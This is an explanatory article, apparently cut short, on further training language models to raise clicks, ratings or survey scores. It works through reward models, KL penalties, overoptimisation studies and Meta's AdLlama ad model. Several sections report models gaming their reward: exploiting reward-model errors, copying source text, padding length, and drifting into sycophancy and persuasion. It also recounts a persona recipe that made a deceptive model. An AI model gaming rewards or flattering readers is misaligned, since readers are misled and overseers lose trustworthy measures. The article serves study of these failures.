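# Training language models to write text that scores highly on clicks, shares, sentiment or survey ratings

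## How a measured response becomes a training target

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its initial training, developers can train it further to make it more likely to write text that raises a number measured from readers, such as the share of people who clicked on an advertisement, the upvotes on a post, the thumbs-up ratings on a chatbot's replies, or the shift in people's answers to a survey question. This number is called the reward signal, and it can be based on almost anything people do or report after reading.

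The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and their choices provide the training signal. Clicks or survey answers can replace those choices, and the rest of the training process stays much the same.

### What further training changes

At each step, a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model writes exactly that text. So for any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible text. Further training shifts probability from some texts to others by changing the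 model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

Pretraining, the first round of training, makes the model good at predicting ordinary text, much of it from the internet. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

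The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example texts token by token. This works when somebody can supply the right text. A company that wants an advertisement more people click on doesn't have that text, only its old advertisements and a record of how each one did. Lambert points out that training on preferences evaluates a response as a whole and also teaches the model what to avoid. Clicks and ratings suit that kind of training because they measure the response to a whole text, without identifying which words produced it.

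### Fitting a reward model to the outcomes

The general method has four steps. First, developers collect texts and their outcomes. Second, they train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the outcome from the text. Third, they train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Finally, they test the new model on real people, ideally in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results.

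The data are usually preference pairs, which are two texts for the same situation with a label for the one that did better. Keeping the situation the same matters because an advertisement for free ice cream will beat one for tax software whatever the wording, and a reward model trained on that comparison would learn about the products instead of the wording. Some signals are rates instead of choices, like the click-through rates behind Meta's advertising model. Developers can either predict the rate directly or pair up texts and label the one with the higher rate.

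A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single score, r. To connect scores with labels, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this loss over all pairs:

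loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

If the reward model scores the winning text one point above the losing one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the winning text three points lower, the loss is 3.05. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently prefers the losing text, and training corrects those mistakes most strongly.

### The objective, worked through for three texts

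With a reward model in hand, the obvious thing to do would be to find the text with the highest score and always write that. The trouble is that the reward model has only seen certain kinds of text. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain, optimisation shifts the language model towards outputs unlike those in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores have little behind them. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the original model:

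objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average over the texts the new model might write. Each text contributes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, weighted by its new probability. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the original would rarely have written. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

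Suppose that for some prompt the original model can write only three texts, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The best text is the one the original model writes least. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one text to another cannot improve the objective, and this requires r − β log(new probability / original probability) to have the same value for all three texts. Solving for the new probability gives

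new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that the last step is to divide by the total. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. They add up to 2.15, and dividing by that gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| | Text A (reward 0) | Text B (reward 1) | Text C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
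| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always text C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Halving β nearly doubles the share of text C. Always writing C earns the highest reward, but at β = 1 its objective value is 2.00 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is worse than the 0.50 from leaving the model unchanged. A text with zero probability under the original model stays at zero for any β, so in this sense the method reweights what the model could already produce.

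### Ways to use a reward model

A real model can produce far too many texts for anyone to list them all and apply the formula, but several methods achieve some of the same effect.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. The language model writes n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the reader the one with the highest score. With the three texts above and n = 4, the reader gets A with probability 0.13, B with 0.53 and C with 0.34. The method is easy to set up and switch off, but every reply takes n times as much computation to generate.

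Rejection sampling starts the same way and then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate the candidates that scored highest. Afterwards one sample per reply is enough. (Some papers use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring texts and lowers it for the others, over thousands of small updates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the score a text should get, favours texts that score above it, and clips each update so that no single batch changes the model much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the separate estimate and instead samples a group of texts for one prompt, then compares each text's score with the group's average.

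The β in an actual training run can look surprisingly small next to the one in the worked example. Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. With a β that small, the formula would put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring text, so their models presumably stayed near the original because training ended after 6,000 steps. Choosing how long to train is therefore as much a decision about drift as choosing the penalty.

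### Clicks and survey answers

Behavioural signals, such as clicks, shares and return visits, are by-products of ordinary use. They cost almost nothing to record, and a large platform has millions of them. They are also confounded, because whether someone clicks depends on the picture, the price, the hour of day and the people the platform chose to show the text to, as well as on the words. Randomly assigning texts to readers deals with this confounding, but most historical records lack random assignment. Even with random assignment, people still click for reasons nobody wanted to encourage, such as irritation or a headline that withholds the point.

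Survey signals come from asking people directly whether a reply was helpful, whether a passage is descriptive, or how far they now agree with a policy. Each answer costs money. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) estimates that a ten-minute chat with a participant paid $20 an hour costs about $3.30, so $100 million would pay for 30 million chats. That would give a company a lot of training data, but most researchers can't afford it and work with thousands of answers.

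Survey answers can also mislead. Barnes notes that asking people what they think straight after trying to persuade them measures a short-term effect, and that what people profess may differ from what they believe and act on. Follow-up surveys help, but they cost more and fewer people answer them. Thumbs-up buttons fall somewhere between clicks and surveys, because they collect opinions at no cost to the company, but only from users who feel like giving them.

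Barnes argued more broadly that engagement and persuasion are unusually well suited to machine learning. An attempt to persuade someone takes minutes or hours, so the training algorithm does not have to trace a success back through months of earlier actions. Feedback is fast and plentiful, from A/B tests of advertisements or from paid participants. Skilled human persuaders provide examples to imitate, and the mood a person expresses during a conversation gives an early hint of the result. Barnes thought learning to persuade would be much easier than learning to act in the world over days to years, even if the reward depended on someone's opinions several days later.

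The comparison that carries the argument is with explaining things correctly. To train a model to persuade, a developer can ask labellers whether they feel persuaded. To train it to explain correctly, the developer needs experts who can check the explanation. The cheap signal scales and the expensive one does not. Barnes concluded that companies might build persuasive systems without meaning to, just by training on naive customer feedback, because such feedback favours replies that tell people what they want to hear. (Researchers now call this sycophancy: pleasing users at the expense of what is true or good for them.)

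In the best reply under the essay, a commenter argued that advertising has had fast, abundant feedback for years, yet rigorous studies find its effects to be tiny and looser methods greatly overestimate them. The evidence included a 2017 study that followed 2.2 billion Google advertisements through to purchases and sign-ups. It was the most favourable large result the commenter knew of, and the effects were still small. Another commenter defended direct-response marketing, where the seller can measure sales from each version of a message, but named no study despite repeated requests. Barnes had already conceded part of the first commenter's argument, writing that political canvassing seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

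This reply is a good reason to doubt that a better-tuned advertisement will change anyone's mind about much, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about training. A learning algorithm needs a dependable difference between two texts. The difference can be small if there is enough data to detect it. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a click-through rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0% takes about 160,000 showings of each text, which a big platform can collect quickly. Nobody has data on that scale for slower outcomes, like a lasting change of opinion, and there the commenter's point and Barnes's own doubts reinforce each other.

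### Overoptimisation

Whatever the signal, the language model trains on the reward model's predictions about readers rather than on readers' actual responses. Those predictions contain errors, and with enough optimisation the language model learns to produce text that exploits them. The score then keeps rising while the real outcome stops improving or gets worse. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

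The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to plot the real outcome against the amount of optimisation, but that would have needed an enormous number of human judgements. They instead replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) and used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and scored the results with the gold model.

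The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's own score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, Gao and colleagues found these curves for the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a larger a means a bigger gain and a larger b means an earlier decline. For best-of-n sampling, a is also the slope of the curve at the start. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope there, so Gao and colleagues note that its formula probably does not hold very close to the original model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance the text is no better than the original model's. The reinforcement-learning curve bends over more slowly, peaks at d = exp(a/b −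 1), and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it held.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves fell off later. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. A higher KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve without raising it, much like stopping the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

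The curve turns down because, for the texts the model ends up writing, higher scores no longer mean higher true value. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the gain from picking high-scoring texts is real. The true value would therefore keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of how the relation can fail. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers well past the point where length helps.

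Later work found a curve of the same shape in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

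Remedies have been partial. One is to train several reward models and combine them, for instance by taking the lowest score, so that a text does well only if all of them rate it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach. Another is to collect new comparisons of what the current model writes, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the final score. Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of humans. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, most of all when they kept every earlier comparison in the training data. In most set-ups the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained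 after the fourth in all of them.

The biggest gap in the 2022 results concerned data: Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

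If the true rewards of different texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a model that drifts at most K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. This limit explains the square root in the older curves. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and contain no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed what comes from picking the best of 2M texts, roughly σ√(2 log 2M). The lower of the two limits applies. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since allowing less drift wastes data and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

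Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest trained reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and only the larger reward models gave statistical grounds for preferring the square root. Returns diminish steeply under either formula. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √log M by only 1.4. The theory assumes that texts are unrelated, so judging one gives no information about another, but a useful reward model has to generalise between texts. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the rule than the proof is, though the rule has not yet been tested with human judgements.

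All these experiments use a model in place of people, so the fourth step of the method, the trial on real users, is necessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough without fresh human judgements, and Meta's failed twelfth version of its character chatbots is an example from production. Trials on real users do not settle everything either. Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that they could not study the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. An A/B test that counts clicks will reveal a reward model that predicts clicks badly, but not a text that wins clicks by misleading readers, because the click-through rate really does go up.

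## Cheerful and descriptive prose from a few thousand judgements

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to make GPT-2 write cheerful stories. The model had 774 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. The experiment includes all the parts of the method in a simple form, and the paper reports how many human judgements each style took.

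### The 2019 experiment

GPT-2 had learned mostly from web pages, so the researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it continue each for another 24, about a sentence. Labellers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, compared four continuations of each excerpt. For one task they chose the "most positive and happy" continuation, taking into account the moods of the characters and the narrator. For the other they chose the most vividly descriptive, counting only physical details such as how a scene looks or smells.

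The researchers trained the reward model on 5,000 of these four-way choices per task, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for four texts. They then used PPO to train GPT-2 on two million continuations, adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for cheerfulness and 6 for description. They asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they dropped the penalty in a test run with an automatic sentiment score, GPT-2 wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and such text was scored as 99.97% likely to be positive.

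Ziegler and colleagues tested the result on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers judging each comparison. The table shows the share of excerpts on which the majority preferred the model tuned with 5,000 choices.

| Compared with | Cheerfulness | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Model tuned on a review classifier | 77% | – |
| Model tuned with 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
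| Model tuned with 5,000 choices gathered during training | 50% | 48% |

The samples suggest how the tuned model won. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In a continuation from the untuned model, somebody asks "can I help you?", while in one from the tuned model the constable "smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". Of the random continuations printed in the paper's appendix, seven of the tuned model's nine mention a smile, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. The KL penalty kept the sentences grammatical but didn't stop the model from relying on smiles as an easy way to sound cheerful.

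The win rates also come from the same pool of labellers who supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues call this perilous because the win rates show that the model fits those labellers' judgements, but not that the judgements capture what anyone cares about.

### How few choices were enough

Models tuned with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 choices did about equally well, and results got worse only below 5,000. The researchers concluded that 2,500 were enough for cheerfulness. Their descriptive model did poorly with 2,500, but they attributed this to chance in the training run. They did not repeat runs often enough to measure how much results vary by chance, so these thresholds are rough.

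The labels were noisy too. Two labellers judging the same four continuations for cheerfulness agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Suppose every labeller picks the most popular continuation with probability p and the other three equally often. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3, which equals 38% when p is about 0.56. A single choice therefore misses the favourite about 44% of the time, but over 5,000 choices the errors mostly cancel out.

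In another run, the researchers replaced the labellers' judgements with the score of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on a few thousand human judgements of story continuations for 77% of excerpts. One of the classifier run's continuations, in a story about a man called Gunnar, begins "I love this. I love this whole room," which reads like a hotel review.

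### The flipped sign

During the project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so GPT-2 was trained towards the lowest-scoring text while staying close to natural prose. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run that had gone wrong, similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

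In the formula for the best achievable model, the bug replaced exp(r / β) with exp(−r / β). In the earlier example with three texts, at β = 1, this raises the share of the worst text from 0.60 to 0.83 and cuts the share of the best from 0.10 to 0.02. The training algorithm works equally well in both directions, so it can use a reward model for cheerfulness to produce gloomy text. The rule meant to keep offensive text out had trained the reward model to score such text very low, so the reversed sign favoured it.

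### Other targets

*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018) used a politeness classifier as the reward for a chatbot, and human judges found the replies more polite with no loss of dialogue quality. A word-by-word analysis traced much of the reward to "sir" and "sorry". In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), chatbots trained on users' reactions became more polite, cheerful and supportive as a side effect. The researchers devised phrase counts to measure this change after they had noticed it.

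To reduce toxicity, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used Perspective, an online service that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The reward was one minus that score. Scoring after every sentence, instead of once at the end, brought toxicity lower in fewer training steps. Using the score itself as the reward would train the model to write more toxic text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 with five tags, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", so that the tag supplied when generating text could control its toxicity. The paper used "nontoxic" for generation, though the model had also been trained on the other four tags.

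Reading level can be scored without labellers, because standard formulas estimate it from word and sentence length. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. Using one of these formulas as the reward made training unstable and often left the jargon in place. They then rewarded short sentences and common words separately, giving common words most of the weight. This made the abstracts about six US school grades easier, moving them from postgraduate to high-school level. The improvement was roughly twice that from supervised fine-tuning, whose training examples were only slightly simpler than the original abstracts. *RephQA* (2025) similarly rewards health answers for a reading level near sixth grade and a low share of professional terms.

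Training often makes answers longer even when developers don't intend it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that in ordinary RLHF, longer answers could explain 70% to 90% of the gain in reward on two datasets. Training with length as the only reward did about as well as the standard method. The preference for longer answers has persisted in models that judge text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that these models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%.

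### What makes a style learnable

Readers have to agree at least a little on the style. Classifier scores give a rough idea of how much this agreement varies between styles. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained a classifier for each of several styles and measured its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Sentiment and formality reached 0.90, irony 0.78, and a seven-way choice of emotion only 0.53, though seven classes are harder to tell apart than two.

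Humour is more difficult. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, learned from comparisons instead of absolute funniness scores because what people find funny depends on the audience and annotators often disagree. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges on pairs of texts for which people had stated a preference. On humorous writing, three general models from 2025 matched the human choice 52% to 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A specially trained judge reached 61% on humour and 80% on poetry.

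Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to train for humour without human judges. A second language model continued each conversation as the other participant, and the reward included the probability that it would begin by laughing. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied that probability by nearly 600 on average. After Larson removed laughter from the text being scored, training raised the combined score, which also covered repetition and staying on topic, from 0.65 to 0.74. The humour component rose by 0.0092, below the preset target of 0.015, and two repeats with new conversations also fell short. No people rated the jokes, so even this small rise may not mean that they got funnier.

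A style also has to show in a short passage. A reader can judge the mood of one sentence in seconds, but has to read the whole article to judge a summary of it. Ziegler and colleagues used the same method on summaries, with 60,000 choices, and the model learned to copy, taking 98% of its sentences on news articles straight from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labellers wanted to work fast and could do so by picking the summary that copied. Agreement among labellers doesn't guarantee that they are judging the right thing. They agreed with each other more often on summaries than on cheerfulness (46% against 38%), but agreed with the researchers less often (38% against 44%, with a margin of about five points either way).

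Finally, the original model has to write in the style occasionally, because training can only reinforce text that the model produces. For cheerfulness and description, choices among the untuned model's continuations were as useful as choices gathered during training, so those continuations must have varied enough to teach both styles. Text in the desired style can be quite rare, though. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 samples and 6 nats to the best of about 1,100. GPT-2's training selected less strongly than this, since its reward fell well short of the best possible at a given divergence.

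Combining styles makes this problem worse. De Langis and colleagues wanted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write text that was both negative and informal. They point out that if the model almost never writes text with both qualities, training can settle on the easier one and stop exploring. When the reward was the sum of the two style classifiers' probabilities, 38.5% of texts had both styles. Varying the weight on each probability according to how its classifier responded to the text raised this to 60.25%.

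### Written descriptions in place of labels

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that training for these styles took so little data because a pretrained model has already learned much about sentiment. Newer models have learned far more, and researchers have been replacing labels with written descriptions of what they want. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores answers against checklists. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a prompted language model marks each text as good or bad, and this generally worked better as a reward than a trained reward model did. *HumorGen* (2026) has a language model rank jokes and uses the ranking to tune another model.

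*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the fewest human labels, stopping after 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice, checks whether they pick the preferred answer, and revises them if they do not. A second step removes duplicate criteria. With the resulting criteria, the model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on a standard test of reward models, against 78.2% for a reward model trained on 26 million pairs.

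The comparison overstates the effect of the 70 pairs. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on that test without any criteria, so the pairs added 6.5 points. A stronger trained reward model of similar size scored 86.5%. Still, the criteria were good enough for training. When Xie and colleagues used the judge to label training data for another model, that model's win rate rose from 42.8% to 57.0% on a test that corrects for length and other aspects of style. Labels from the reward model trained on millions of pairs gave 50.3%.

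Small numbers of preference pairs help much less without a capable judge to interpret them. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned a small model to write sonnets with 65 to 325 pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no reward model. This improved on supervised fine-tuning by at most 0.28 points on a score of about 42, and the largest set, of 325 pairs, gave no gain. Those pairs covered only 65 prompts, so most repeated the same openings.

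In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to adopt 11 personas without human preference labels. They wrote about ten first-person sentences for each persona. The personas included a humorous one, a poetic one, a sycophantic one and one designed to mislead users. A larger model answered prompts in character, the model being trained answered them normally, and DPO trained it to favour the in-character answers. The model was then trained on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in its new character.

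To test the result, Maiya and colleagues started each conversation with an ordinary answer from the untrained model and had the tuned model continue. A classifier identified the persona from the continuation with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95 across three small models. The recipe worked for the malicious persona as well as the kind ones, so ten sentences can now produce the sort of model that a bug produced in 2019. Training on the malicious persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a truthfulness test from 45.9% to 34.1%. Models did all the judging of style, which they acknowledge could make the evaluation circular.

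Describing a style to a model works best when the style has a name and the model already understands it. It works less well for the taste of a particular group. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the *New Yorker* magazine's weekly cartoon contest, in which readers rate thousands of captions. Models had to tell a caption ranked in the top ten from one ranked around 1,000th. Earlier models were right about 67% of the time. GPT-4o reached 76% when given better descriptions of the cartoons and written explanations of the jokes, but instructing it to judge like various kinds of reader made little difference. Fine-tuning on the crowd's ratings from 279 contests raised accuracy to 82.4%.

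*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language-model judges to train creative writing and found that the tuned texts still grew more alike in style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested older reward models, which output a single score, on 1,800 pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. These models agreed with human readers only 52.7% of the time. Judges that write out an assessment did considerably better, but their accuracy varied widely by genre.

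## Clicks on Facebook advertisements

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) at Meta, which owns Facebook, used click counts to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites Facebook advertisements. They describe the work in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. For the cheerful stories, labellers had to read and judge every text, whereas Facebook's users supply judgements without knowing it when they click on an advertisement or scroll past, and the platform already counts the clicks. The researchers call their method "reinforcement learning with performance feedback". It is ordinary RLHF with labels taken from clicks, in which preference pairs are used to train a Bradley–Terry reward model, and PPO then trains the language model against it.

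Businesses use the model through a tool called Text Generation. A business types in an advertisement, and the model suggests variations that the business can select, edit or ignore. The business can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat that had only had supervised fine-tuning. It learned to imitate rewrites that a 70-billion-parameter version produced under instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". A second model also learned from rewrites by human contractors, and AdLlama is that second model with reinforcement learning added.

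### Same advertisement, different wording

An older Meta feature let advertisers test several handwritten texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and targeting criteria the same. Meta could therefore largely separate the effect of the wording from that of the picture, the product and the audience. Jiang and colleagues took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had each been shown at least 2,000 times. They paired texts from the same advertisement and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner, which gave them about 7 million preference pairs.

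They also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts. A model can predict rates well by recognising which products draw clicks, but that doesn't help it choose between two texts for the same product. When a model is trained on pairs of texts for the same product, whatever the two texts share cancels out, so the model can lower its loss only by learning about wording.

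Jiang and colleagues say that such data let them attribute the difference in CTR directly to the text, but this claim is slightly too strong. The older feature searched for the version that engaged people best rather than only splitting readers at random, and the delivery system influenced which people in the target audience saw each version. A text could therefore get a higher CTR partly because the system showed it to people who were more likely to click.

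### How often the better text wins

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Problems with the labels may explain many of its errors.

Suppose one text has a true CTR of 3.0% and another 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 impressions. On average the first gets 60 clicks and the second 66. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 + 2,000 × 0.033 × 0.967), or about 11 clicks. The expected lead of 6 clicks is 0.54 standard deviations, so the second text gets more clicks about 71% of the time, if ties are split evenly. Ten times as many impressions would increase the expected lead tenfold but the standard deviation only about threefold.

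| Impressions per text | Expected clicks at 3.0% | Expected clicks at 3.3% | Better text ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 3.3 | 55% |
| 500 | 15 | 16.5 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 66 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 600 | 660 | 96% |

If every pair were like the one with 2,000 impressions, a reward model that always picked the better text would match only 71% of the labels. A model that picked the better text two times in three would match 57% (2/3 × 0.71 + 1/3 × 0.29). A model that matches 57% of noisy labels can therefore be picking the better text noticeably more often than that. This is not an estimate of AdLlama's true accuracy, because real pairs differ in both traffic and CTR gap.

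Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, found that models picked the winning product title more often when their training data came from products with more traffic. They used real data from Taobao and Tmall, two shopping sites owned by Alibaba. They trained separate models on pairs of titles from products with up to 100 page views, with 100 to 500, and with more than 500, then tested all three on heavily viewed products. The models picked the winner 52.3%, 54.9% and 57.6% of the time, respectively.

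Noise is also why Meta trained on clicks rather than purchases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which advertisers usually want, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If one click in twenty led to a purchase, 2,000 impressions of each text in the example would yield about 3 purchases for the weaker text and 3.3 for the better one. The better text would come out ahead only 55% of the time.

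### How a weak predictor can raise an average

A predictor that picks the better of two texts only slightly more often than chance can still be useful across many advertisements. Suppose every advertisement has two possible texts, with true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%. Choosing at random gives an average CTR of 3.15%. A predictor that picks the better text 57% of the time is wrong about 43% of the advertisements, but it raises the average to 0.57 × 3.3 + 0.43 × 3.0 = 3.17%, a relative gain of 0.7%. One that is right two times in three raises it to 3.20%, a relative gain of 1.6%.

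Choosing from more texts increases the gain. If scores and click rates both follow bell curves, picking the highest-scoring of ten texts gains 2.7 times as much as picking the higher-scoring of two, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 gains 4.4 times as much. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it shifts probability towards high-scoring texts over many thousands of samples. With overoptimisation, higher scores eventually stop going with more clicks, and the gain ends.

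A later experiment, mostly by Meta researchers, used an even less reliable predictor. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small ranking model on one advertiser's past randomised tests. The language model wrote five variants of a human-written text, the ranking model ordered them, and the language model used this ranking to write five more. After repeating this many times and having people review the results, the researchers tested 40 machine-written texts and 10 human-written ones as promotional emails to 5.1 million recipients.

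The text that the ranking model ranked first came 43rd out of 50. Yet the six best texts were all machine-written, and the best of them had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human text. In two smaller trials, the lead was 46.7% for push notifications and 36.2% for emails.

The 45.1% is not a measure of what the ranking model contributed. There were four times as many machine texts as human ones, which gave the machine more chances to produce a winner, and the trial included no machine texts written without the ranking model's help. Lee and colleagues stress that its top 30 contained five of the six texts that beat the best human one. A random 30 would do at least as well about one time in five. (The machine texts had already come through the ranking model once, which probably left only differences it found hard to judge.)

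The better evidence comes from a separate offline check. A second ranking model, trained on different experiments, scored the texts. After one round of refinement, the median text scored higher than 91% of the first drafts. The average gain was 0.355 points after one round, 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three, so the team stopped at one. Even a weak predictor seems able to guide the writing, but only briefly, and this check used a model in place of readers.

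### The objective and the choice of a checkpoint

During training, AdLlama tended to write longer and longer advertisements. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a charge for length to the usual objective:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model) − α × expected length

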